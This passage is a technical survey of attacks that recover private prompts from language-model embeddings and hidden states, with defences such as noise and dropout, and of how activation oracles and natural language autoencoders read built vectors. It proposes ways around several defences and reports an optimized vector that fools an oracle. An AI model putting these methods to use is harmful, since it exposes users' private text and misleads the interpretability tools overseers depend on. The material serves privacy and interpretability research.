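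ZSInvert (2025) searches for the text without this training. A general language model proposes next tokens, the encoder embeds the resulting texts, and the search keeps those whose embeddings are most similar to the target. The language model is not tailored to the encoder, so the same procedure works on any encoder that accepts queries. A corrector, which does need training, can follow the search.

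In the noise tests by Wang and colleagues, ZSInvert had a BLEU score of about 1 for both encoders, so it can have recovered very few texts exactly. Its token F1 was 15 for GTR-base and 12 for GTE-base, far below the scores of even the Vec2Text version trained without noise. Wang and colleagues did not test ZSInvert on clean embeddings, so these results apply only to noisy ones.

The search seems to do much better by cosine similarity. Its texts reached 0.86 on GTR-base and 0.96 on GTE-base, compared with 0.92 for Vec2Text on clean GTE-base embeddings, where Vec2Text recovered most of the words. So a search guided by similarity can get very close to the target with largely the wrong words. Morris and colleagues found few texts with high similarity and low BLEU, but they looked only at Vec2Text's outputs, and Vec2Text has learned to produce the kind of text that embeddings usually come from.

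ZSInvert has the advantage of not depending on a training collection. Its token F1 stayed between 13 and 19 on five unfamiliar kinds of text, including news and medical exam questions. Vec2Text's score varied far more, but it never fell below 27 when the model was trained on noisy embeddings.

*Zero2Text* describes a similar method that recovers more of the wording. It also lets a language model propose tokens, but it embeds most candidates with a model on the attacker's own computer. A linear map, refitted during the search, translates those local embeddings into the target encoder's space, and the method sends only the most promising candidates to the target encoder. Given the embedding of a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, the method produced a fluent description that got BACnet's purpose right but used different sentences, so an attacker would learn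 what the passage was about without recovering its text.

This method used an average of 2,180 encoder queries per text, while Vec2Text with a beam of eight used 3,144. The difference in tokens was larger, about 13,900 against 82,600, because many of this method's queries are only the first few words of a sentence. ZSInvert was also designed to use few queries, but Wang and colleagues did not count them. Most of Vec2Text's queries come from beam search. Without it, each round needs only one query, so 50 rounds take about 50. In the reproduction, that was enough to recover 59% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly.

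## Search and trained inverters tested in one study

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, by Dong, Meng and colleagues, tests both a search and a trained inverter on hidden states, whereas Vec2Text and its rivals recover text from embeddings. The study uses six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each target consists of the hidden states of all the tokens in a text. *Rep2Text* points out that the search needs all of these states, so it cannot be used on the last token's state alone.

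The search also needs the model's weights, while the inverter needs only training pairs.

### Embedding Recovery

Dong and colleagues started from an older search they call Token Selection. Like SODA, it scores every token at every position, but it lacks SODA's decay and resets. Its token F1 was zero on layer 2 of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Their first replacement, Embedding Recovery (ER), leaves tokens out until the last step.

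1. Put a vector of zeros at every position where a token's embedding would normally go.
2. Run these vectors through the model up to the target's layer, and measure the squared distance between the resulting states and the target states, over all positions together.
3. Use the gradient of this distance to adjust all the vectors at once. The default is 50,000 such steps.
4. Take the vectors from the step with the smallest distance. At each position, output the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the fitted vector.

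The fitted vectors sometimes grow much longer than real embeddings, and step 4 then picks the wrong tokens. An optional penalty discourages this. It passes random batches of fitted vectors and real embeddings through a small random network and penalises the difference between the two averages.

ER works well on shallow layers, but by layer 8 of Llama-2 the gradients reached a length of about 10^12. The gradient at the input is a product with one factor for each layer in between, so eight layers that each enlarged it 32 times would produce a gradient of that size. Consistently large gradients do little harm because the optimizer is a version of Adam, which corrects for their size. Sudden jumps are worse, since one enormous gradient makes the following steps tiny until Adam's running average comes down again.

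### Token Basis Selection

For deeper layers, Dong and colleagues use Token Basis Selection (TBS). It follows the same steps, but builds the vector at each position from a set of weights z:

ŵ = α arctan(zB)

Here the rows of B are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and α is 5/π. For Llama-3-8B, B has 4,096 rows. The arctan function applies to each number separately. The search adjusts z instead of ŵ.

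According to the study, TBS has a smaller search space than Token Selection. For Llama-3, TBS has 4,096 weights per token, about a thirtieth of the 128,000 scores that Token Selection needs. This may explain why TBS beats Token Selection, but it can't explain why TBS beats ER on deep layers, because ER also adjusts 4,096 numbers per token. The change of axes doesn't shrink the gradient either, because switching from one set of perpendicular axes to another leaves the gradient's length unchanged.

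The arctan is a more likely reason. It multiplies the gradient for each entry u of zB by

α / (1 + u²)

which is about 1.6 when u is near zero and about 0.016 when u is 10. Entries that have grown large therefore barely move, and no entry of ŵ can exceed 2.5. With TBS, gradients on deep layers stayed about as small as on shallow ones.

The starting point may matter too. ER starts at exactly zero, while TBS starts slightly away from it. Llama's normalization divides each state by its size, so it magnifies small changes the most at zero. The study didn't test the two changes separately.

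### A T5 model as the inverter

The trained inverter translates hidden states into text as if they were a sentence in a foreign language. It uses T5-base as the translator, with an adapter in front that the study calls a projection module. Adding this module improved token F1 by 33% on GPT-2's middle layer. The smallest GPT-2 already has hidden states of the right size for T5-base, so the module probably does more than change the number of dimensions.

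Dong and colleagues trained one version on Instruction-2M, a large collection of short prompts, and another on NoRobots, a set of about 9,500 general instructions, some of them long.

### Results on short prompts

For the search, they used 479 prompts from Instruction-2M, none longer than 63 tokens, and the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Layer | Search | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
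| 2 | ER | 52.6% | 88 |
| 8 | ER | 6.1% | 88 |
| 8 | TBS | 48.2% | 83 |
| 16 | TBS | 31.7% | 69 |
| 24 | TBS | 27.4% | 75 |
| 32 | TBS | 4.0% | 56 |

At layer 8, ER has a higher token F1 than TBS but only an eighth as many exact matches, because it gets a few tokens wrong in nearly every prompt. TBS recovers almost half of the prompts exactly and averages an F1 of only about 66 on the rest. By layer 16, ER fails almost completely, with an F1 of 8 on a sample of 200 prompts.

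The states at layer 32, the last layer, contain enough information to recover at least six times as many prompts as TBS did. The logits can be computed from these states, and the inverter of Morris and colleagues recovered 25.4% of the same prompts exactly from the logits.

The trained inverter's target was layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had learned from Instruction-2M, so the other two collections were unfamiliar.

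| Test prompts | Average tokens | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-2M | 26 | 61.4% | 97 |
| NoRobots | 89 | 13.0% | 66 |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 0.0% | 73 |

Longer prompts are harder to recover exactly, but other factors also affect recovery. The SyntheticGPT prompts are twice as long as the NoRobots prompts but have a higher F1.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the inverter does even better than their search on familiar short prompts, but the figures come from different models and layers. The inverter's 61.4% comes from Llama-3.1 at layer 16, and the search's best result, 52.6%, comes from Llama-2 at layer 2. Using the search's layer 16 result, 31.7%, would widen the inverter's lead, but the models would still differ, and Llama-3.1's vocabulary is four times the size of Llama-2's. They did not test both methods on the same model with short prompts.

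### Results on long prompts

The long prompts allow a closer comparison, because both methods were tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at layer 16 and on the same collections, which include one of programming problems and one of questions to mental-health counsellors. The search was tested on the 25 longest prompts from each collection and the inverter on the 100 longest. The table shows token F1 and includes results for the middle layer of the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

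| Target model | Method | Mental-health questions | Programming problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | TBS, best settings | 97.9 | 92 or more |
| Llama-3-8B | Inverter, 3 passes through its training data | 78.6 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Inverter, 10 passes | 88.8 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | TBS | 88.3 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Inverter | 90.8 | 60.4 |

On the smaller model, the search scores higher on both kinds of text. On the larger model, the two methods score about the same on mental-health questions, but the search's score is uncertain by roughly five points either way. That score also came from a higher learning rate than the one that worked best on the smaller model.

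TBS scored 96.7 on another set of medical questions. On the longest prompt in the study, a medical question of 4,112 tokens, its F1 was 87, and most of the recovered text was readable. It recovered none of the long Llama-3 prompts exactly.

These scores are far higher than the 69 for short prompts at layer 16 of Llama-2, but both the model and the settings differ. For long prompts, the best results came from a learning rate of 0.0001 and cosine distance between states. For short prompts on the deeper layers, Dong and colleagues used squared distance and a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred times higher. They report trying 0.001 at layer 16 without improvement, but mention nothing lower. The results by layer may therefore underestimate how well even TBS can perform.

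The learning rate matters on long prompts. With squared distance, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered F1 from 90.6 to 78.5 on mental-health questions and from 76.2 to 49.6 on programming problems. Even with good settings, the search went off course on one of four prompts examined closely on the 70B model, ending with an F1 of 73.

Qwen models were much easier to invert. At layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TBS exactly recovered 64% of the longest prompts from one programming collection and 50% from another. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it exactly recovered 13% from the first collection, though its F1 was still 99. Dong and colleagues suspect that Qwen's attention layers reveal more because they add bias terms that Llama's lack. That might explain why Qwen was easier to invert than Llama, but not why the two Qwen models differed, since they share an architecture.

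### The inverter's failure on code

The inverter for long prompts was trained on general instructions. It worked well enough on mental-health questions, which are ordinary prose, but on the 8B models it could not produce meaningful text for the programming problems. Training it for ten passes through the data instead of three improved its results on the mental-health questions but made no difference on the programming problems.

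The outputs with a token F1 of 40.6 had a BLEU score of only 2. Any two long English texts share many common words, so a token F1 of 40 can mean almost nothing on prompts of this length. The inverter for the 70B model did better, with a BLEU score of 21.

In one failed case, the prompt asked for a database query and included a table. The inverter reproduced the request correctly but replaced the table with hundreds of repetitions of T5's marker for an unknown token. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training data must cover every token in the target text. But the tokenizer may also be part of the problem. T5's standard vocabulary has no token for a curly brace, so the inverter couldn't write one however much code it was trained on.

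The search also did slightly worse on programming problems than on medical text, but for a different reason. It recovered the code well, and most of its additional errors were in the English descriptions.

### Stray tokens and missing sentences

The search and the inverter can score similarly but make quite different mistakes. The search replaces words with stray tokens, often from other languages. In one prompt the date 2/2/2017 became "två017", which begins with the Swedish word for two, and other outputs included fragments of Russian and Korean. Elsewhere the search returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend". The fitted vector was closest to the embedding of "boyfriend", and "friend" came third.

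The inverter produces text with no stray tokens, but it sometimes leaves out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a long prompt. Dong and colleagues consider this a disadvantage for an attacker, because the missing sentence may be the important one.

A missing sentence is also harder to notice. A Korean fragment in an English question is obviously wrong, and the reader can often guess the missing word, but a fluent text may show no sign that a sentence has been left out. With a full-state target, the number of states equals the number of tokens in the prompt, so an attacker who knows the target model's tokenizer can tell when the output is too short. The re-encoding error would also show where the output first goes wrong.

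### Why the search gets worse with depth

Dong and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy partly to deep-layer states containing fewer features of the input. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because Thomas and colleagues recovered 99.7% of prompts of up to 50 tokens from layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B by searching one token at a time. The information is therefore still present at that depth, but TBS does not recover it.

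Unlike SIPIT, ER and TBS ignore the order that causal attention provides. SIPIT tests candidates from the vocabulary one token at a time, which avoids the difficulty of testing whole texts. Dong and colleagues describe testing candidates from the vocabulary as almost impossible for models of this size, which is true when the candidates are whole texts.

The joint search minimises a sum over all positions,

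sum over t of ‖f(w₁ … wₜ) − h*ₜ‖²

where f gives the state at position t, the w's are the fitted vectors and h*ₜ is the target state at that position. Only the first term depends on a single unknown vector. The term for position 40 depends on 40 of them. While the first 39 are still wrong, this term pulls the fortieth towards whatever best compensates for their errors, and it disturbs the other 39 as well. A search from left to right avoids this because, when it reaches position 40, it has already replaced the first 39 vectors with real tokens. Each layer of attention mixes the positions again, which is probably why the joint search suffers more on deeper layers.

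A small total distance doesn't prove that the fitted vectors are right, either. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes a similar joint search, ActInv, and bases it on the injectivity theorem, on the grounds that a distance near zero should guarantee perfect reconstruction under ideal conditions. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved the theorem for texts, so it doesn't rule out that other vectors, which aren't the embeddings of any tokens, produce nearly the same states.

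The remedy is to test real tokens, which ER and TBS never do. Step 4 uses only the similarity between embeddings. In the "boyfriend" example, running the three nearest tokens through the model after the correct prefix would have identified "friend". The variant by Słowikowski and Majewski, which fits one vector at a time and then tests the nearest tokens, recovered 97.5% of prompts from the last layer of GPT-2, although GPT-2 is much smaller than Llama-2 and the prompts were shorter.

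The study therefore understates how well search can work with a full-state target and exact weights, and the inverter's lead on short prompts is weak evidence about search in general. Even joint search may be better than the Llama-2 results suggest. It worked well on Qwen2.5-Coder, and *What Does the Server See?* calls ActInv "remarkably effective" in tests on Qwen3 and Falcon3 models.

### When the attacker has only similar weights

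Companies often run a fine-tuned version of an open model and keep the new weights private. An attacker who finds out which model the company started from can still try the search with the original weights.

Dong and colleagues identify the target model's family by training a separate autoencoder, a small network that compresses and reconstructs vectors, on the states of each well-known open model. The autoencoder that reconstructs the target's states with the smallest error indicates the family. This method sorted models derived from Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly.

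The attacker can then use the original weights unchanged, or first fine-tune them so that the model's states on some sample texts match the target's. The table shows token F1 for TBS at layer 16 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and squared distance. Llama-3-Doctor is Llama-3 fine-tuned on medical instructions.

| Weights used in the search | Target model | Mental-health questions | Programming problems |
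| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 (exact) | Llama-3 | 90.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3 | Llama-3-Doctor | 32.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned to match | Llama-3-Doctor | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3 | Llama-3.1 | 27.5 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned to match | Llama-3.1 | 30.8 | 16.7 |

The search mostly fails with approximate weights. Its best result, 43.4, has a BLEU score of only 16. Fine-tuning to match the target model helps against Llama-3-Doctor but hardly at all against Llama-3.1, which differs more from Llama-3. The sample texts were general instructions, which may be why the gain on Llama-3.1 is smallest for programming problems.

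When the target was Llama-3-Doctor, basing the axes of TBS on the directions in which Llama-3's embeddings vary most lowered F1 from 32.1 to 14.8. The same axes had improved the search with exact weights. They suit Llama-3's embedding table, which differs slightly from Llama-3-Doctor's.

When the joint search uses the wrong weights, the vectors that reproduce the target states in Llama-3 differ slightly from the ones that produced them in the other model, and a small shift is enough to change which token is nearest. A search that tests real tokens one position at a time might handle wrong weights better, since it only needs the right token to give a state closer to the target than any other token does. The study didn't test whether it would.

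The inverter transfers between models much better than the search does. Dong and colleagues trained it on states from Llama-3.1 and applied it unchanged to Llama-3. Its F1 on mental-health questions was 78.6, close to its score on Llama-3.1 itself. The search reached at most 30.8 in the opposite direction between the same two models. The inverter does not match vectors to their nearest embeddings, and its prior favours ordinary text when the states differ slightly from those it was trained on.

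This tolerance probably depends on how closely the models are related. The study found that models with a common origin have similar states, while separately trained ones are easy to tell apart. PILS, for example, lost more than half its token F1 between Llama 2 and the unrelated Mistral.

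## Activations unlike those of ordinary text

An inverter trained on Llama-3.1 could recover text from the states of Llama-3 because the two models are closely related. Many target states differ much more from an inverter's training data. Some come from unusual text, such as a password or a database table. Others come from ordinary text but have noise or rounding errors. Researchers also create states by adding a steering vector, averaging several states, or patching (replacing one state with a state from another text).

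The right answer depends on the case. Unusual text produces its own state exactly, so a method should find it. Usually no text produces a blurred state exactly, but the text it came from is normally still the closest match. A built state may have no right answer.

### Unusual text

A search has no training data, so it doesn't depend on the text resembling any. SIPIT inverted random tokens at least as quickly as prose, and SODA recovered most short random strings, although it did better on natural text. Trained inverters degrade more on text unlike their training data. One replaced a database table with markers for an unknown token, and Vec2Text did much worse on long texts from collections it wasn't trained on.

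Failure is also easier to detect with a search, which ends with a measured distance between the target and its best candidate. Checking a one-shot inverter's guess requires re-encoding the text and measuring its distance from the target. This takes only a single pass, but one-shot guesses are rarely exact, so the error has to be compared with a baseline. A good baseline would be the inverter's errors on held-out texts from its own training collection. A much larger error would show that the guess is bad, but not whether the text was unusual, the state was noisy or someone had constructed it.

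A search on a full-state target can sometimes determine whether any text produces the target states. If the weights are exact and no token in the vocabulary reproduces the next state after a correct prefix, then no text produces them.

### How much noise a search can take

The half-gap rule describes the worst case, in which the noise points straight from the right state towards a wrong one. Random noise rarely does that. Suppose it adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ to each of the d numbers in a state. The error vector then has a length of about σ√d. But only its component along the line between the two states can make the wrong one look closer, and that component has standard deviation σ however large d is. If the states are Δ apart, the wrong token beats the right one with probability

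Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 12σ this is about one in a billion. Even with 128,000 wrong tokens at that distance, the chance of an error is only about one in 8,000. Yet in 4,096 dimensions the noise is about 64σ long, more than ten times the 6σ that the half-gap rule allows.

A search benefits from this only if it ranks the tokens instead of accepting the first one within a fixed distance. In the example, the right token lies about 64σ from the noisy target and the wrong ones about 65σ, too close for a threshold to separate reliably.

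### Tests with noise, rounding and dropout

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong and colleagues tested several ways a client could disguise the layer-16 states of Llama-3-8B before sending them to a server. They tried to recover mental-health questions from the disguised states with their T5 inverter, which they had trained for ten passes over general instructions. They measured how useful the model remained with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

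| Defence | Setting | MMLU accuracy | Inverter's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 65% | Token F1 88.8 |
| Rounded model weights | 8 bits | 65% | Token F1 88.8 |
| Rounded model weights | 4 bits | 62% | Token F1 88.6 |
| Dropout on the states | 70% or more of the numbers set to zero | About 25% | Cosine similarity above 70 |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Standard deviation 0.01 | Below 40% | Almost unaffected |
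| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1 | About 25% | Attack fails |
| Laplace noise on the states | ε = 5,000, numbers clipped at 200 | Mild drop | As good as without noise |

In most rows, the noise damages the model before it stops the inverter. The dropout result is weaker than it looks, though, because a cosine similarity of 70 is weak evidence that the inverter recovered the text. In the same study, some outputs on programming problems scored 77 with a BLEU score of 0.13. The defence in the last row is based on differential privacy, which limits how much more likely one text can be than another, given what the attacker sees. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which gives no practical protection at ε = 5,000.

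Dong and colleagues report results for their search, Token Basis Selection (TBS), against only one defence, Laplace noise. TBS recovered nothing meaningful, even at the weakest noise they tried.

The failure probably comes more from TBS than from search in general. TBS fits 4,096 free numbers per token to 4,096 measured ones, so its fitted vectors can reproduce the noise. A search over real tokens chooses from only about 128,000 options per position, or 17 bits, which is too few to fit the noise. This may be why the attack in *Hidden No More* worked despite noise. Dong and colleagues suggest removing the noise before the search starts, which would help TBS because it would have less noise to fit.

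Some of the other defences should do little to stop an adapted search. Rounding the weights adds no noise if the attacker searches with the same rounded weights. Dropout sets some numbers to exactly zero and multiplies the rest by a known factor. States without dropout almost never contain exact zeros, so the attacker can see which numbers were dropped and compare only the others. With 80% dropout, about 819 of 4,096 numbers remain. These are exact apart from the known scaling, and should be more than enough to identify one token out of 128,000.

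Noise on the input embeddings is harder to classify. The noisy embeddings fully determine the state, so a search over continuous vectors could in principle recover them exactly. The search would then have to guess that the token nearest each recovered vector is the original, and whether that guess is right depends on how large the noise is relative to the gaps between token embeddings.

### Steered states almost surely have no exact preimage

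Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number λ, to the state at every position. Mishra and colleagues asked whether any prompt could produce the steered state without steering. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their states are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering is very unlikely to move a state from one of these points exactly onto another.

Three theorems formalize this. Each compares the steered state of one prompt with the natural state of another, at any position in either prompt, and holds with probability one over the model's random initial parameters.

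- If v is random, the two states differ.
- If v is a difference of means, computed from at least two prompts in each set, the two states still differ.
- If somebody chooses v so that the states coincide at one position, they differ at the next.

As in the proof of the injectivity theorem, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters at which the two states differ. This is easy for a random v, because setting v to zero gives the same distance as in that proof. It is harder when v is a difference of means, because v then changes with the parameters.

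Mishra and colleagues therefore construct settings by hand. For two states at positions i and k, they switch off the layers and the token embeddings, so that each state is just its position vector, Pᵢ or Pₖ, and choose these vectors to point in different directions. Steering then turns one state into the other only if every prompt in one contrast set has length k and every prompt in the other has length i. They rule this out by assuming prompts of different lengths.

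Another assumption is that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that this is true of all practical contrast sets, but chat templates put the same markers around every prompt, so prompts for chat models do share tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, because one step that uses the assumption only has to exclude the case where all prompts in one set end with one token and all prompts in the other end with a different one. A shared template also excludes this case, since it makes both sets end with the same token.

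Averages should have no exact preimage either, by the same kind of argument, although the theorems don't cover them. A patched-in state does have an exact preimage on its own, because it came from a real text. But the full set of states after patching has none, because the earlier states determine the prefix and, by injectivity, the patched state almost surely comes from some other text.

### Tests on steered prompts

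Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). They used two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an evil persona, and tested each on ten prompts.

SIPIT recovered the original prompts from natural states in all three models, with distances close to zero. It failed at the first token every time it was given steered states, and no token in the vocabulary gave a state near the target.

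The researchers read the states at the layer where they had steered. Each steered state there is the natural state plus λv, so its distance from the original text's state had to equal the length of λv. No other token gave a state close to the steered one either. This second finding is informative because it rules out any text whose states match from the first position onwards, though not a longer text with extra tokens in front.

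When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. The noise formula suggests that this is because only the component of λv along the line to another token's state can change which token is nearest, and there is little reason to expect a refusal vector to point from one token's state towards another's. An attacker could probably do better by recovering λv and removing it. Chat prompts start with a known token, and if the steering covers that token too, subtracting its natural state from its steered state gives λv. The attacker can then subtract λv from the other positions and run SIPIT as usual.

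Search on a steered state can often identify the text the model was processing, but it can't find a prompt that would have the same effect as the steering. The nearest-token prompts produced the ordinary, unsteered replies.

To test longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing. But its states were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as the number of examples grew. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly. These results are only suggestive, because a long prompt also changes the states in many ways unrelated to refusal. Measuring only the movement along the steering vector would have been a better test of whether the examples act like steering.

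Other attempts also failed. An automatic prompt optimizer produced a prompt that told the model how to begin its answer, but the model still refused. Llama copied the steered answer word for word when prompted to, but the states still did not match.

### Close matches are still possible

An activation with no exact preimage can still be very close to one that a text produces. Changing one number in a natural activation by a billionth almost surely leaves it with no preimage in exact arithmetic, but the original text is still as good an answer as anyone could want. In practice, it matters how close a text's activation can get to the target, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

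The theorems also don't cover rounding. Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern in a 4-bit version of Llama, but counting shows a real gap for single vectors. By the capacity bound, texts longer than about 1,931 tokens outnumber the possible states of 2,048 16-bit numbers, so some very long text might match a steered vector exactly. It would probably be gibberish, and nobody could find it. This counting argument doesn't apply to full-state targets, because each extra token adds 32,768 bits to the target but only 17 bits of choice in the text.

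The theorems also don't apply to continuous inputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) argues that many building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, meaning that some input vector produces nearly any given output. Where this holds for a whole model, a search over continuous vectors can reduce the distance to zero even for a steered state that no text produces. This is another reason to test real tokens.

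*One Token Can Be Enough* shows that steering can be close to prompting for a single attention head. If the steering vector is chosen to imitate a prompt, the head's output is the same under both for certain queries (the vectors a position uses to look up information elsewhere). For other queries, the difference in output is at most proportional to the query's distance from the matching ones. This doesn't show that a whole model's states would stay close to those produced by the prompt, because a model has many heads in many layers.

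Ordinary steering vectors probably don't imitate any prompt very well. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the effect of a prompt as a change to the reply's activations that depends on both prompts and on the tokens generated so far, whereas standard steering adds the same vector everywhere.

A prompt can still produce the same behaviour as steering without producing the same activations. Mishra and colleagues made models start their answers to harmful requests with the word "Here". By a count of stock refusal phrases, Llama-3-8B's compliance rose from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. A version with extra safety training never complied after "Here" but did so 91% of the time under steering. The first result means that the theorems can't prove that a steered behaviour is impossible to produce with a prompt.

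### What trained readers make of built vectors

A trained reader has no way to reject a vector. It also loses one sign that something might be wrong, because many readers discard the vector's length. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) designed it to accept differences between activations and features from sparse autoencoders as well as ordinary states. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, give the formula for inserting a state h:

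r̃ = r + s‖r‖ · h/‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own state at a placeholder token, and s is normally 1. The oracle receives the direction of h but not its magnitude. If two models barely differ at some position, the difference between their states may be mostly rounding error, but the oracle receives it as strongly as it would a large difference.

The same is true of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), pairs of models in which a verbalizer describes an activation and a reconstructor rebuilds it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested NLAs on vectors built from word analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", the researchers added the states for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the state for "man". Across four models and about 30,000 analogies, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word,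 and the descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

The third word alone might have suggested the answer, as "woman" might suggest "queen". To check, the researchers looked only at analogies where descriptions of the third word's own state never mentioned the fourth. The success rate was still 77% to 82%. So an NLA can give a sensible description of a vector that probably has no exact preimage.

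NLAs do worse on plain differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that this is because subtraction removes the component that all of a model's activations share. The analogy vectors keep that component, since their weights of +1, +1 and −1 sum to 1. Averages and steered states also keep it, which may be why trained readers can often read them.

To improve the NLA's reading of differences between activations, the researchers subtracted the original model's states from those of models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, then trained the NLA further with a bonus for naming the word. On words held out of this training, the share of descriptions in which Qwen2.5-7B's verbalizer named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while it mostly mentioned the other models' secrets less than 2% of the time. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Before the extra training, the verbalizers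 often produced "book" whatever the secret was, so naming a concept is weak evidence unless one knows how often the verbalizer names it anyway.

Fine-tuning a model can also shift its ordinary activations outside the range an NLA handles. On the secret-word versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the variance explained fell by an average of 0.31 for prompts about the secret. On Qwen2.5-7B and the two Gemma models, it changed little or rose. The original Qwen NLA was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which has had far more extra training than any of these models.

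Bazzani and Mossing tested steered states by adding a vector for each of dozens of concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B and checking whether the NLA's description mentioned the concept. The NLA was trained on layer 24, but its descriptions mentioned the concept more reliably when it was given states from layer 12 or 18. Later layers have evidently changed the added vector by layer 24. Rewarding accurate claims made descriptions of ordinary text more reliable but made the NLA somewhat worse at detecting added concepts, possibly because the judge compared claims with the text, which doesn't contain the concept.

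They also averaged states over windows of up to 256 tokens. If a signal occurs at one position, averaging over w positions divides it by w, while unrelated content shrinks by only about √w, so the signal gets lost. A signal at every position keeps its size and becomes clearer as the unrelated content shrinks. Both effects appeared. The secret word, which was concentrated at the start of the reply, became harder to recover as the window widened. Signs that the model had invented a fact became easier to find as the window widened, until it was longer than the invented passage. Training the NLA partly on averaged states helped it recover both secret words and added concepts from wide windows.

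### Whether a reader can warn of its own mistakes

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems of current oracles. It would help if an oracle could flag its own guesses. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether four oracles could do this on the secret-word task, where they named the right word in 17% to 65% of samples.

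Asking an oracle how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100, gave no useful signal. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer. Asking the question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the possible words are known, scoring each one directly is better still, and more than doubled one oracle's accuracy.

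However, agreement only measures whether the oracle answers consistently, and an optimized vector can make it consistently wrong. In a small test on Google's Gemma 2 9B, gradient descent adjusted a vector until the oracle assigned over 99% probability to the model thinking about birds. Adding this vector to the model made it name five birds when asked for five animals. A second vector, optimized to leave the model's final states unchanged, had the same effect on the oracle, but the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion when it was added. Twenty samples from the oracle would almost certainly have agreed on birds for both vectors. The method worked reliably only for birds, so the test shows that a vector can mislead an oracle, but not how often this happens by accident.

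An NLA offers a different check, since its reconstructor measures how much of the vector the description preserves. A poor reconstruction is a good reason to distrust a description, but a good reconstruction is weaker evidence that the description is correct. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

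*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) mentions a test that supports them. The test compared NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that had started from different example descriptions. One that started from deliberately false descriptions explained 68% of the variance after training, against 70% for one that started from normal descriptions, but fewer than 1% of its claims were plausible. For the normal one, 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. When every example ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds of training. Apparently the training removes words that waste space, but keeps false ones if the reconstructor can use them.

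A more direct check, suggested by the bird vectors, is to change the model's state and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld discuss an example from the original NLA study. Claude was writing a couplet, and the description of its state at the line break mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two resulting vectors. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

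## Targets that are single directions

A direction has no original text to recover, and nothing fixes how far along it an answer should lie.

The direction may be a steering vector, the axis of a single neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each feature in the dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines how active the feature is in a state h,

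a(h) = σ(e · h + b)

where b is a learned offset and σ turns low values into zero. The decoder vector is what the autoencoder adds to the sum, multiplied by a(h).

Search now maximizes a score instead of minimizing a distance:

x̂ = argmax over x of v · f(x)

Here v is the direction, a unit vector, and f(x) is usually the state at the text's last token. The dot product v · f(x) is the projection of the state onto v. For a sparse-autoencoder feature, the activation a(f(x)) replaces the projection.

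### Projection, cosine similarity and distance

Take a space with two dimensions, the direction v = (1, 0) and three texts.

| Text | State | Projection onto v | Cosine similarity to v | Distance from 6v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| B | (4, 3) | 4 | 0.80 | 3.6 |
| C | (6, 8) | 6 | 0.60 | 8.0 |

Text C has the highest projection onto v, but its state points 53 degrees away from v and has a larger component along the other axis than along v. Text A has the highest cosine similarity with v. Matching by distance gives an arbitrary answer, because a direction has no length of its own and the nearest state depends on the length chosen for v. A length of 2 gives text A, 6 gives text B, and 20 gives text C.

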